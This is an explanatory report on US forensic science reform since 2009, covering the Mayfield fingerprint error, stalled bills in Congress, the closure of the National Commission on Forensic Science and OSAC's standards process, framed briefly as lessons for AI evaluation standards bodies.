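# Lessons from US Forensic Science Reform for AI Evaluation Standards Bodies

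## What did the 2009 report find, and what did it ask Congress to build?

Forensic science, the examination of evidence for criminal investigations and courts, has been under reform in the United States since February 2009, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told Congress that much of the field lacked a tested scientific basis. Several bodies have since tried to write standards for forensic laboratories and get the laboratories to follow them. People who work on AI safety evaluation, which means testing whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous or whether its safeguards work, now face a similar job and can look at seventeen years of results from the forensic reforms.

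Some forensic work is ordinary laboratory chemistry or biology, such as identifying a drug or reading a DNA profile. In much of the rest, an examiner compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print, the scratches on a bullet with those on a bullet test-fired from a suspect's gun, or a bite mark with a cast of someone's teeth. The examiner then uses their own judgement to decide whether the two have the same source.

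The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) reported that most forensic laboratories belonged to the police or other law enforcement agencies. The head of the laboratory answered to the head of the agency and competed with the rest of the agency for money. Since 1993, the Supreme Court's Daubert test had required federal judges to check that expert evidence was reliable. Yet in reported criminal cases, trial judges rarely excluded or limited testimony from prosecution experts, and appeals courts routinely upheld decisions to admit it.

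### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI for help, and a database search listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible match. The FBI Laboratory declared the print to be Mayfield's on 19 March, and agents put him under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April the Spanish police sent back a report marked "negativo", meaning that they had not matched the print to Mayfield. The FBI did not re-examine the print, and it arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, after two weeks in custody, and received an apology. These dates come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

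The FBI's procedure had four steps (analysis, comparison, evaluation, and verification by another examiner), and the mistake got through all of them. The two men's prints happened to be unusually similar, but the Inspector General also blamed circular reasoning. The examiners had let Mayfield's known print influence what they saw in the print from the bag. They relied on extremely small details and explained away the differences. Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the identification more sceptically and caught the error if the suspect had been more ordinary.

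The case was so damaging because the FBI had previously claimed that its fingerprint method had an error rate of zero, as *The National Commission on Forensic Science* (Epstein, 2018) recounts. A federal appeals court was still quoting FBI testimony making that claim in 2009. A single mistake shows that the rate is not zero, though it isn't enough to establish the true rate.

### Standards before 2009

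A standard is a document that sets out how people must or should do a task, so that others can check whether they did. In forensic science, standards were usually written by Scientific Working Groups, each covering one discipline, such as DNA, fingerprints or firearms. The FBI Laboratory had led the effort to set up the groups, and the Justice Department supported them. Jill Spriggs, who ran California's state crime laboratories, described their work at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2012, published as *Improving Forensic Science in the Criminal Justice System* (2012). The DNA group included practising forensic scientists from federal, state and local laboratories, along with some academics and outside consultants. The groups wrote guidance on training, proficiency tests, report writing and the interpretation of results.

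The groups could not make anyone follow their standards. The 2009 committee found that the standards were often vague and that nobody enforced them "in any meaningful way". Spriggs told the senators that the DNA group had federal backing that the others lacked, although the other disciplines made up more than 90 per cent of the laboratories' work. The groups also had close ties to the practice they wrote standards for. Stephen Meagher, the FBI examiner who testified to the zero error rate, appeared before the committee on behalf of the fingerprint group.

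The working groups were not standards developing organisations (SDOs), which are bodies such as ASTM International that publish standards through a formal consensus procedure. Senate staff later defined an SDO by its openness, balance of interests, consensus, due process and right of appeal. A panel of invited experts does not have to provide any of these.

In the disputes that followed, people on both sides confused accreditation with validation. Accreditation is a finding by an outside body that a laboratory has and follows a quality system that meets a stated standard. For crime laboratories, that standard is usually ISO 17025, which is used internationally for testing laboratories of every kind. Validation means testing a method on cases with known answers to learn how often it is right and under what conditions.

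Peter Neufeld, co-founder of the Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to free wrongly convicted people, illustrated the difference for the Senate Judiciary Committee with a medical example. A parent takes a child with a sore throat to a clinic that has the best accreditation in the country and fully certified staff. If nobody ever validated the test for strep throat, the parent still cannot trust the result. Later in the hearing, Spriggs told the chairman that ISO 17025 contains more than 400 requirements, including validation. An assessor can therefore check that a laboratory has a validation procedure and keeps records of it, but cannot supply basic research that no one has done.

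### What the committee found

Congress had asked for the study, partly at the urging of forensic practitioners who wanted more money for their laboratories. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a statistician, chaired the seventeen-member committee. Its members included the director of Virginia's state forensic laboratory, two medical examiners, academic scientists and lawyers.

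The report's most quoted finding was that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been "rigorously shown" to trace evidence to one particular person or object and no other, consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Tracing evidence to a single source in this way is called "individualization". The finding was narrower than the headlines about it. The committee did not find that fingerprint examiners were usually wrong, and it did not evaluate each discipline in detail. It thought that chemical and biological methods generally had a stronger scientific basis than comparison methods, and that fingerprint analysis had more research and better protocols behind it than bite mark analysis. A method too weak to identify an individual might still narrow the pool of possible sources. For instance, examining a hair under a microscope could provide some information about the kind of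 person it came from.

The committee complained that few forensic disciplines had adequate measures of how often their examiners were wrong. It cited experiments by the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues in which fingerprint experts changed their decision about the same print when they saw it in a different context. The committee saw no sign that the field had made a sufficient effort to deal with such bias. In court, examiners used terms like "match" and "consistent with" that had no agreed meaning. Most laboratory reports left out the methods used and gave no indication of uncertainty.

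Nothing in the system forced forensic practice to improve. Most jurisdictions did not require laboratories to be accredited or examiners to be certified. The committee did not expect the courts to compensate for this, because trial judges decide alone, often without scientific training and with little time, and appeal courts defer to their decisions. The committee thought DNA analysis had turned out differently because the federal government had steadily funded academic research as well as casework.

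### The institute that Congress did not build

The committee made thirteen recommendations. The first and most important was that Congress create and fund a National Institute of Forensic Science, an independent federal agency with a full-time administrator and an advisory board with members from many fields. The institute would establish and enforce best practices, set the terms for mandatory accreditation and certification, pay for peer-reviewed research, and fund state and local laboratories on conditions meant to make them more reliable.

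The grant conditions were clever because the Constitution makes it hard for Congress to dictate to a county crime laboratory or rewrite a state's rules of evidence. But the laboratories were short of money, and the committee had "every reason to believe" that conditional federal grants would change what they did. Another recommendation would have used incentive funds to remove public laboratories entirely from the control of police and prosecutors.

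The committee considered giving the job to an existing agency but rejected all the candidates. The National Science Foundation knew how to run research but had very weak ties to forensic work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, had an eminent history in standards, but its forensic programme was modest and the committee doubted that practitioners would accept NIST as a leader. The committee rejected the Justice Department most firmly. The department's mission is to enforce the law, while forensic science has to serve the defence as much as the prosecution, and the committee held that a governing body could not be "principally beholden to law enforcement". It added that the department's research funding had not met the field's broad needs. The committee wanted the new agency to be informed by the existing system but in no way committed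 to it.

Senator Patrick Leahy, a former prosecutor who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the first Senate bill in January 2011. It proposed an Office of Forensic Science within the Justice Department, a location the 2009 report's committee had ruled out, and an advisory board with a majority of scientists. According to the bill summary in ProPublica's *Criminal Justice and Forensic Science Reform Act of 2011* (2011), the office's director would "establish, implement, and enforce" standards for accreditation and certification. Leahy introduced another bill in March 2014 with a Republican co-sponsor, John Cornyn. The director's task was now to "establish, lead, and oversee implementation", according to the official summary of the U.S. Congress' *Criminal Justice and Forensic Science Reform Act* (2014). The bill still proposed to deny federal funds to any laboratory that lacked accreditation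 or certified staff.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Commerce Committee, took a science-led approach in the Forensic Science and Standards Act, which he introduced in 2012 and again in 2014. A related House bill was introduced in 2013. An April 2014 staff draft, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Forensic Science and Standards Act of 2014* (2014), assigned NIST to coordinate voluntary standards and authorised $36 million over three years for that work. The Attorney General would "promote" the standards and require the Justice Department's laboratories to adopt them "as appropriate". The draft also wrote into statute the National Commission on Forensic Science, an advisory committee that the department had set up in 2013, and exempted it from the rule that such committees lapse after two years unless renewed. Four days later, an amendment drafted for the Senate Commerce Committee (2014)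 proposed removing the exemption.

None of these bills proposed the independent agency that the committee had asked for. Leahy's office would have had leverage over laboratories, but it would have been part of the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal cases. Under Rockefeller's bill, a measurement agency would have set standards that hardly any laboratory had to follow.

All of the bills failed without a vote of either chamber. Leahy's two bills never left the Judiciary Committee, and Rockefeller's first bill and the House version also stalled in committee. Rockefeller's second bill got furthest. The Commerce Committee approved it by unanimous voice vote on 9 April 2014, but it didn't reach the Senate calendar until 8 December, according to LegiScan's *Forensic Science and Standards Act of 2014* (2014). That Congress ended days later.

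Most bills in Congress fail, and no one has shown that a particular objection caused these bills to fail. Few of the recorded objections were to standards as such. At the 2012 hearing, the police, laboratory and prosecutors' representatives all said they wanted national leadership, but they disagreed with the reformers about who should be in charge. Scott Burns of the National District Attorneys Association complained that the 2009 committee had not included a single prosecutor, and asked for more practitioners and prosecutors in the governing structure. Spriggs said, "We are not looking for Federal oversight", and offered as a model the Australian and New Zealand institute, which coordinated laboratories with a staff of six. Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, said he trusted cross-examination in open court more than a federal bureaucracy.

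They also disagreed about how much was wrong. Burns compared the 294 DNA exonerations since 1989 with some 220 million serious prosecutions and called that a pretty good record. The comparison is flawed because the exonerations include only the errors that could be detected. DNA can settle guilt in only a small minority of violent crimes, and Neufeld pointed out that in many of those the biological evidence has since been lost or destroyed.

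Some laboratories also worried about money. Stephanie Stoiloff, who ran the Miami-Dade police laboratory, reminded the senators that a billion dollars had gone to DNA backlogs alone without clearing them. In 2014 Senator Kelly Ayotte relayed the New Hampshire laboratory's fears of unfunded mandates, according to the American Statistical Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Forensic Science Bill* (2014). The association backed Rockefeller's bill but declined to support Leahy's because it put the office in the Justice Department.

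Gabel (2014), in *Realizing Reliability in Forensic Science from the Ground Up*, blamed gridlock, turf fights and stiff resistance from some constituencies, and gave up an earlier call for a federal agency in favour of reform that started in the laboratories. The most likely explanation is that no single design had enough supporters. Putting the office in the Justice Department lost Leahy support among scientists, and moving it out would have made already nervous prosecutors and police more nervous. Two Senate committees shared responsibility for the subject, so nobody had to settle the matter.

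### How a standard acquires force

Without an institute to enforce them, forensic standards have had to get their force from elsewhere. There are seven main routes.

| Route | Who can insist | What a laboratory loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, through a regulator or the courts | Whatever penalty the law sets |
| Licence | A licensing agency | The right to do the work |
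| Accreditation | The accrediting body | Its accreditation, and anything that depends on it |
| Condition on money or data | A funder, or the keeper of a shared database | The grant, or access to the data |
| Court ruling | A judge | The use of its results at trial |
| Employer's order | The head of the agency that owns the laboratory | Nothing from outside; staff may face discipline |
| Voluntary adoption | Nobody | Perhaps some reputation |

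A standard is binding if someone outside the organisation can enforce it, so the first five routes are binding and the last two are not. Accreditation is harder to classify. A laboratory that volunteers for it can also drop it, so it binds only where a statute, a funder or a court makes something else depend on it. The 2009 committee wanted to make accreditation mandatory for that reason. An employer's order can work quickly, but the next employer can cancel it just as quickly, and it applies only within the agency. An Attorney General can instruct the FBI Laboratory but not state, county and city laboratories, and state and local prosecutors handle about 95 per cent of American criminal cases.

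## Why was the National Commission on Forensic Science closed after four years?

The National Commission on Forensic Science (NCFS) closed because Jeff Sessions, the new Attorney General, chose not to renew its charter, which was due to run out on 23 April 2017. Federal advisory committees end after two years unless they are renewed, so Sessions could close the commission by letting its charter expire.

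The Justice Department and NIST created the commission in 2013 under a written agreement, after the first reform bills had stalled in Congress. The same agreement led to the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which reviews technical standards, while the commission dealt with policy. The Deputy Attorney General and the director of NIST co-chaired the commission. Commissioners could send the Attorney General nonbinding recommendations or publish statements of views, which offered general guidance without requesting action from the Attorney General. Both went out for thirty days of public comment and then needed a two-thirds vote.

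The National Commission on Forensic Science had no power over any laboratory. If the Attorney General accepted one of its recommendations, the recommendation became an order to the Department of Justice's own employees. *Reflecting Back* (2017), the commission's closing report, acknowledges that accepted recommendations bound nobody else. The department could only use its grants to encourage others to follow them.

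The commission also started late. Its charter dates from 23 April 2013, but the department did not name the members until January 2014, and they first met on 3 February, more than nine months into the first two-year term. Attorney General Eric Holder renewed the charter once, in April 2015, according to *The Justice Department’s Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017), a post on a forensic science law blog.

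### Who sat on it

The commission had about forty members, about thirty of whom could vote on its documents. Its members included prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges, police officers, laboratory directors, medical examiners, a victims' advocate and research scientists from fields such as physics and chemistry. The only statistician, Stephen Fienberg, died before the commission closed.

Epstein, a law professor who served on the commission throughout, observed that experts in pattern comparison were "notably absent". Several members ran or worked in crime laboratories, including those of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, but hardly anyone had made a career of comparing fingerprints, bullets or bite marks, the work whose scientific basis the 2009 committee had doubted most. Epstein called this choice "subversive", whether or not anyone intended it, because it broke with the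 tradition of letting each discipline define itself. The commission could ask awkward questions more easily without these experts, but their absence also gave examiners a reason to reject its answers.

The commission soon had to consider whether the word "science" fit every forensic discipline. A subcommittee proposed calling the laboratories and examiners that the commission's documents would address "forensic science service providers". At the October 2014 meeting, one commissioner abstained because of the word "science", and the discussion turned to disciplines that had not shown an adequate scientific foundation. Someone suggested removing the word. The commission did not settle the matter until 1 May 2015, fifteen months after its first meeting, when it defined forensic science as the application of "scientific or technical practices" to evidence. The phrase "service providers" stayed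 in use. Epstein thought the new definition at least implied that some of the disciplines were not scientific.

Early in 2015 the Justice Department tried to stop the commission from voting on a recommendation its members had drafted, which called for the department's laboratories to open their files to defence lawyers even where the rules of criminal procedure did not require it. The department said the subject was outside the commission's mandate. Jed Rakoff, the only federal judge on the commission, resigned in protest and returned after Sally Yates, the newly appointed Deputy Attorney General, reversed the decision. The dispute took place under President Obama, so friction between the commission and the prosecutors who hosted it existed well before Sessions took office.

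### What happened to the recommendations

The commission adopted 20 recommendations and 23 statements of views. *Two Misconceptions About the End of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2017) points out that the total of 43 is a poor measure of its work, because it often issued a views document and then a recommendation on the same topic. The same post notes that none of these documents judged which forensic techniques are valid, although some of the commission's admirers believed it was doing so. The commission asked for NIST to do that.

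An appendix to the National Commission on Forensic Science's closing report lists the Attorney General's replies to the commission's 20 recommendations. Six recommendations led to orders to the Justice Department's own laboratories or prosecutors. Eight got something weaker, such as a referral to another agency, a promise to explore the idea, or an unfinished survey. The remaining six had received no reply when the commission closed.

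Many people who write forensic reports and testify about them work in police units or coroners' offices, and nobody knew how many there were or what they could do. In August 2014, the commission recommended that the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical office, draft a proposal for a nationally representative survey. It was the commission's first recommendation, and the department accepted it twelve days later. By April 2017 the survey was still not complete, and the commissioners put it first on their list of unfinished work. Accepting a recommendation evidently committed the department to very little, since it faced no deadline or penalty.

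The recommendation for universal accreditation made more progress. In April 2015 the commission recommended that every forensic laboratory and unit become accredited. In November the department ordered its own laboratories, except those doing digital work, to get and keep accreditation, and told its prosecutors to use accredited laboratories "when practicable". It also rewrote the terms of two grant programmes to support accreditation elsewhere. In January 2017 the commission made a recommendation on digital laboratories, which drew more than 90 public comments. The department had not responded to it when the commission closed.

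It is hard to say how many laboratories became accredited because of this. Andrew Goldsmith, an Associate Deputy Attorney General, told the commissioners he had heard that no recommendation had mattered more to forensic practice, and that more laboratories than ever were seeking accreditation. The Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations' *Forensic Service Providers Support Attorney General Sessions Forensic Initiative* (2017) reported that 99 per cent of state laboratories were accredited, but that many smaller operations still were not, mostly because of the cost. Most laboratories spend tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to stay accredited. Accreditation would have changed small local units the most, but an order to federal laboratories did not apply to them.

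The department could weaken a recommendation before adopting it, as it did with the code of professional responsibility. The commission proposed a national code in March 2016, and the department adopted a version for its own laboratories that September. The commission's version required examiners to tell everyone affected, including defendants, when they discovered a breach or failure that undermined an earlier report or testimony. The department's version required them to tell prosecutors. A prosecutor who learns of an error may have a legal duty to disclose it, but the change left defendants dependent on the opposing side to inform them. The commission also wanted examiners to communicate fully with both sides once a case was under way, unless a law, court order or legal privilege prevented it. The department allowed discussion with defence lawyers where "permitted by law and agency practice",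 so an agency could restrict it through its own practice.

The department followed two recommendations about court cases more closely. In September 2016 the Attorney General told the department's prosecutors to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law required it, and told its laboratories to make sure their examiners did the same. In January 2017 the department instructed prosecutors to give the defence a detailed summary of a forensic expert's evidence and access to the case record, though the commission had asked for a full report written by the expert. Goldsmith said the new guidance would be part of that year's compulsory training for about 6,000 federal prosecutors.

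### The last meeting

Six research scientists on the commission wrote to Sessions and the acting director of NIST on 6 April 2017, according to the American Statistical Association (2017). They asked for the commission to continue and to keep a strong contingent of research scientists. They warned that limiting the relevant scientific community to forensic practitioners would be "a disservice to that field and to the criminal justice system" (quoted in Costakes, 2017).

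Four days later, on 10 April, Goldsmith told members at the commission's thirteenth meeting that the department would not renew the charter. He explained that any new administration has to realign resources with its priorities, and Sessions's priority was violent crime. The department later added that the commission had "met its initial mandate". The National Association for Public Defense disputed this, saying the commission had been "stopped mid-stream", with no chance to check whether the department was carrying out the recommendations it had accepted.

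According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Sessions Announces New Initiatives to Advance Forensic Science* (2017), the department would appoint a senior forensic adviser, assess the workload and needs of forensic laboratories, and ask the public for comments until 9 June. A subcommittee of Sessions's crime reduction task force would write a strategic plan. Gurman's *Critics worry 'junk science' to reign as forensic panel ends* (2017) reports that this in-house group would consist of prosecutors, law enforcement officials, grant-makers and people from crime laboratories. Costakes reported that it would include no independent scientists. The department also suspended its work on rules for expert testimony and its review of past FBI testimony.

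The adviser was Ted Hunt, a state prosecutor for 25 years and a member of the commission. The Department of Justice put him in charge of its forensic initiatives, including the revived testimony rules and a new programme to monitor what examiners said in court. In August 2017 Rosenstein presented the plans to forensic examiners at a conference in Atlanta (*Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein Delivers Remarks*). He argued that courts should not exclude reliable forensic evidence just because it rests on human judgement. Further policies on quality assurance and laboratory capacity followed in February 2018.

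Nobody outside the department knows how Sessions weighed the decision. Saving money is not a very convincing explanation on its own, because the department replaced the commission, which had cost millions of dollars, with another set of committees, advisers and studies. The clearest difference was who took part. The commission met in public and included scientists and defence lawyers, while its replacement was an internal group made up mostly of people who produced forensic evidence or used it to prosecute. That is consistent with a wish to control the agenda, but the new administration may equally have felt no need to keep an expiring committee left by its predecessor.

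### The prosecutors' case against it

The National District Attorneys Association, which represents 2,500 elected and appointed prosecutors, applauded the closure. It complained that the commission had too few state and local practitioners, was dominated by the defence side, and produced nothing significant for forensic scientists. The association also argued that the Attorney General had adopted very few of the commission's recommendations, and that the adopted ones, such as universal accreditation, repeated what laboratories were already doing.

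The complaint that the commission had too few practitioners is fair. Of the thirty people who voted on its last two documents, only three came from state or county forensic services, according to the record of its final meeting (National Commission on Forensic Science, 2017). State and local laboratories do nearly all of the country's forensic work. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences, the field's main learned society, also raised the shortage of practitioners at that meeting. Yet in *National Commission on Forensic Science*, the academy said it had hoped the commission would be renewed, and it counted fourteen commissioners among its own members.

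The same record does not support the charge that the defence dominated the commission. Two of the thirty voters came from defence organisations, the Innocence Project and the public defender's office in Washington, while three were prosecutors and three were police or sheriff's officers. Some of the law professors and scientists may have sympathised with the defence, and several recommendations did put new duties on prosecutors and laboratories. But the two-thirds rule meant that eleven of the thirty could block anything. At the final meeting, a document on what case reports and files should contain failed despite winning 18 votes to 11, with one abstention. Another, supporting the use of statistics to express uncertainty in testimony, lost by 14 votes to 15. All three police and sheriff's officers and two of the three prosecutors, including Hunt, voted against both documents. All three state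 and county laboratory members opposed the one on statistics.

William Fitzpatrick, the association's chairman, presented its case to the commissioners in person on 11 April. He saw a conflict of interest in letting prosecutors and defence lawyers set policy for laboratories and then use that policy in court to support or attack the laboratories' evidence. He wanted practising forensic scientists to run such bodies, with lawyers, judges and other scientists as advisers. The conflict he described is real, but practitioners also have one when they set the rules for their own work, as does the Justice Department, where Fitzpatrick wanted to put a new Office of Forensic Science.

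The disagreement was about the science as well as the commission's membership. Fitzpatrick told the commissioners that he had not taken the 2009 report seriously, and that his members considered the comparison disciplines, including bite marks, to be reliable science. The day before, the commission had heard from Keith Harward, who spent 33 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit. Six dentists had wrongly agreed that his teeth made the bite mark on a victim. Prosecutors' representatives still defended bite marks after that testimony, so adding a few more practitioners to the commission would probably not have won them over.

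Members who defended the commission mostly praised it for making people who normally met as opponents talk to one another in public. Rakoff considered its range of voices its strength. Suzanne Bell, a forensic chemist on the commission, objected that the Justice Department is "not a science agency", in an article quoted in the Innocence Project's *National Commission on Forensic Science Co-Chair Responds to DOJ's Decision* (2017). Dean Gialamas of the Los Angeles County sheriff's department said he had never seen so much communication in more than 25 years in forensic science. He also criticized the commission's main weakness, telling Physics Today that it was "only an advisory body" and that the field needed one with "teeth" (*US government ends forensic science commission*, 2017).

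### What it changed

Epstein, who served on the commission, found some real improvements and a substantial change in how people talked about forensic science, but also significant failures. He admitted that his evidence was partly anecdote and partly intuition.

Epstein found that the commission had almost no effect on the courts. In June 2017 he searched a database of reported decisions and found only one that mentioned the commission, because an expert witness had cited it when describing his credentials. The best example of its influence on a judge was a 2016 civil case in which Rakoff, a commission member, drew on his time there to reject a handwriting expert's method. Epstein attributed that to the luck of which judge got the case.

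Epstein's strongest evidence that the commission succeeded concerns bias. In December 2015 the commission published the view that examiners should rely only on "task-relevant" information. For example, a fingerprint examiner needs to know what surface a print came from, but not that the suspect has confessed or, as in the Mayfield case, what his religion is. William Thompson, who helped to draft the commission's work on this subject and chaired OSAC's committee on human factors, told Epstein that the term was now in wide use within OSAC. Some OSAC subcommittees were listing the information relevant to each task so that they could include the lists in standards.

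Thompson had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Epstein conceded that nobody could prove the commission had caused the change. NIST had already published a long report on human factors in fingerprint work in 2012, and Dror's experiments were even older. Thompson also reported that some OSAC subcommittees refused to make the lists because they held that everything is relevant in their discipline.

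## How does OSAC approve a standard, and who has to follow it?

NIST has run OSAC since 2014. OSAC inherited the documents of the old Scientific Working Groups, and NIST's *OSAC Roles and Responsibilities* (2014) gave OSAC's subcommittees the job of turning those documents into formal standards. OSAC is not an SDO, so it sends the standards it drafts to SDOs, which finish and publish them. It also keeps the OSAC Registry, a public list of the forensic standards it has approved and wants laboratories to adopt.

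According to OSAC (2026), its 800 or more volunteers work over 100,000 hours a year. Nineteen subcommittees, most of them devoted to a single discipline, draft the standards. Eight scientific area committees supervise the subcommittees, and the Forensic Science Standards Board governs the whole organization. Under the charter that OSAC (2025) issued in December, a standard advances only if two-thirds of a unit's members vote for it. The units meet in private unless NIST agrees otherwise in writing, although the 2014 plan promised that area committee meetings would be open to the public.

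### One standard, from draft to Registry

Examiners compare fibres to judge whether, for instance, a few threads on a victim's coat could have come from a suspect's jumper. In March 2022, OSAC asked for public comments on a draft guide to fibre examination by its Trace Materials Subcommittee (OSAC, 2022). The draft required examiners to use at least a stereomicroscope, a light microscope and polarised light to identify a fibre. To compare two fibres, they also needed a comparison microscope and some technique for comparing colour. The draft described at least ten further techniques and let examiners choose among them.

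NIST appointed eight people to review the draft. Five worked in crime laboratories (including the FBI's), two at universities, and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The review ran from 12 April to 19 October, according to OSAC's *STRP Final Report* (2022). The reviewers thought the draft was thorough and well written, and nobody recorded a dissent.

Their comments did address the substance. Some panel members wanted the examiners who run the instruments not to know certain facts that could influence them. The subcommittee replied that some laboratories could not afford this. The panel accepted the answer, but recorded that a lack of resources had ruled out "what might be a useful procedure". The panel also reversed one of its own suggestions. It had persuaded the subcommittee to add round, colourless polyester to a list of fibres too common to be worth much as evidence, but then decided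 that this polyester was more informative than the cotton already on the list.

The draft had no section on how to report results. The panel accepted this omission because it understood that OSAC was preparing a separate standard on interpretation and reporting.

OSAC added the fibre draft to the Registry on 4 April 2023, according to NIST's *OSAC 2022-S-0019 Standard Guide for Forensic Examination of Fibers*. The draft became an "OSAC Proposed Standard", which meant OSAC encouraged laboratories to use it while an SDO worked on the final version.

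The SDO was ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes standards for many industries. Its Committee E30 covers forensic science and has a subcommittee for trace evidence such as fibres. In June 2025, more than two years after the draft joined the Registry, ASTM's *Proposed Forensics Standard for Fiber Examination* (2025) still described the guide as under development. Jennifer Remy, the ASTM member who explained the project to readers, also belonged to the OSAC subcommittee that wrote the draft.

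ASTM takes public comments through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American SDOs. Commenters have to email ASTM for the draft and send back a completed template, as NIST's *open for comment at OSAC* explains. By late November ASTM had published the fibre guide as E3404-25, which it sells for $72 (*Standard Guide for Forensic Examination of Fibers*, 2025). But anyone who opens a free account can read it without paying, according to NIST's *Standards Library*.

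On 7 July, OSAC (2026) replaced its own draft on the Registry with the ASTM version. The same update added the guide to interpretation and reporting that the panel had expected in 2022. The process took more than four years from the start of public comment, though laboratories could use the Registry draft for the last three.

OSAC's other main publisher is the Academy Standards Board (ASB), which belongs to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. ASB has a "consensus body" of 7 to 25 people for each subject. Applicants choose which of six interest categories they represent. ASTM also sorts its members by interest, and in September 2026 its Committee E30 was looking for more members from courts, regulators and companies that supply forensic laboratories.

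ASB publishes its replies to comments, so outsiders can see how it handled each one. One of its documents recommends which death scenes a coroner's or medical examiner's office should attend. OSAC had listed its own draft of the document in November 2022. ASB's first round of comments closed in June 2024. One commenter asked ASB to require measures against bias, such as disclosing in the report what information the office had used. ASB rejected another request as outside the document's scope, but added that an office should respond whenever investigators are concerned that a death might be a homicide. A second round closed in February 2025, and ASB accepted comments only on passages it had changed since the first. The finished document replaced OSAC's draft on 1 September 2026.

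### Why OSAC started listing its own drafts

In its early years OSAC could not have put the fibre draft on the Registry, because its approval procedure began with "a published or completed standard", normally one from an SDO (OSAC, 2015). OSAC's subcommittees were already drafting standards and sending them to SDOs, but the final technical review came only after publication. Reviewers who found a problem with the statistics at that stage could only approve the standard as it stood or turn it down. OSAC later instructed subcommittees that wanted to try again to restart at the appropriate step of the SDO's process.

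NIST announced a reform of OSAC in September 2019. According to NIST's *OSAC 2.0*, experience had shown that missing legal, statistical, quality or human-factors content was hard to add to a finished document. (Human factors means the ways people make mistakes, including bias.) Experts in these subjects had sat on separate resource committees. NIST dissolved those committees and gave their members votes on the subcommittees that wrote the drafts. It also moved technical review and public comment so that they came before the SDO stage.

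NIST expected an SDO to spend one or two years on a standard, and at first planned to post "interim documents" on OSAC's website in the meantime. By the time the reforms took effect on 1 October 2020, it had decided to put these documents on the Registry itself. NIST's *Changes to OSAC’s Structure and Processes* (2020) said this would let laboratories "get a jump on" adopting them.

The change made the Registry more useful but harder to interpret. Some of its standards have been through an SDO, under that body's rules on balance and appeals, while others have only been through OSAC. The SDO can also change the text. OSAC must again accept or reject the published version as written, but its own draft is now on the Registry while it decides. The estimate of one or two years was too low for fibres, which took more than two and a half years to get from the Registry to publication by ASTM. NIST's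 *Registry Approval Process* now warns that the SDO stage "may take several years".

### The changes of October 2025

NIST reorganised OSAC again on 1 October 2025 to make it more efficient. Until then, the governing board approved standards for the Registry. According to NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact*, the board still sets policy and decides what every standard must contain, but no longer approves each standard. A new Standards Review Panel approves OSAC's own drafts, and the area committees approve standards that SDOs have published.

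The new panel has nine voting members: a chair, four researchers or practitioners, and one expert each in human factors, law, quality assurance and statistics. It is permanent and makes the final decision on OSAC's drafts, whereas the fibre panel of 2022 reviewed a single document and could only give advice.

A subcommittee must now get the governing board to approve its idea for a standard before it writes a draft. OSAC then opens the draft to public comment for 30 days, during which the panel does its first review. The subcommittee answers the comments and revises the draft. The area committee and the panel both score the revised draft against the same questions, and the panel decides whether it goes on the Registry. The draft then goes to an SDO. When the published version returns, the area committee scores it and decides whether it should replace the draft.

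| Period | What could go on the Registry | Main technical review | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to September 2020 | Finished standards, normally from an SDO | After publication | Governing board |
| October 2020 to September 2025 | Finished standards and OSAC's own drafts | For drafts, usually before the SDO stage | Governing board |
| Since October 2025 | Finished standards and OSAC's own drafts | For drafts, before the SDO stage | Review panel for drafts, area committees for published standards |

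The charter still lets the board review and approve individual standards "when needed". The September agenda in OSAC's *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026) included a review of the new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies.

NIST also closed OSAC's task groups for statistics and for quality, but kept those for human factors, law and terminology. Each area committee gained up to four voting positions, for human factors, law, quality assurance and statistics. Each position has one vote, even if several people share it. Statisticians therefore got a direct vote on published standards, but lost the official group where they could work out a common view across disciplines. NIST replaced that group with an informal "community of practice" and set up another for the quality experts.

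Three of the 22 subcommittees closed: fire and explosion investigation, forensic odontology (dentistry) and speaker recognition. NIST did not explain in its announcement why it chose those three. Standards in these fields can still reach the Registry if an SDO publishes them, and in 2026 the American Dental Association was revising its standard on identifying people by their teeth. But OSAC no longer has subcommittees for these fields to draft standards or press for better ones. It did add an eighth area committee, for emerging technologies.

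It is too early to say whether the new procedure is faster. The Registry had 245 standards in both December 2025 and April 2026, then grew to 249 in July, 253 in August and 262 (OSAC, 2026) in September. Of the 27 documents added in those last three months, 25 came from SDOs and only two were OSAC drafts. Many replaced earlier versions, so the total rose by much less than 27. In August, OSAC (2026) credited more than 15 additions to its members' in-person meetings, which had resumed that year.

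The 262 standards also include very different kinds of document, so the total does not show how many methods have been tested. Of the 14 added in September, five dealt with training and one was a list of terms and definitions.

### Why the Registry is voluntary

NIST is a "non-regulatory agency" (OSAC, 2023) with no power to license a crime laboratory, fine it or order it to change its methods. Under the charter, OSAC's publications "are not legal documents, laws, or regulations". A laboratory that claims to follow a standard on the Registry has to meet the requirements marked "shall", but nothing in the Registry obliges it to follow the standard.

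Laboratories can choose the standards, "or portions of standards", that suit their situation, according to NIST's *Forensic Science Service Providers*. OSAC can remove a standard from its list, but it cannot penalize a laboratory for ignoring one. Some states and accrediting bodies, however, require particular standards.

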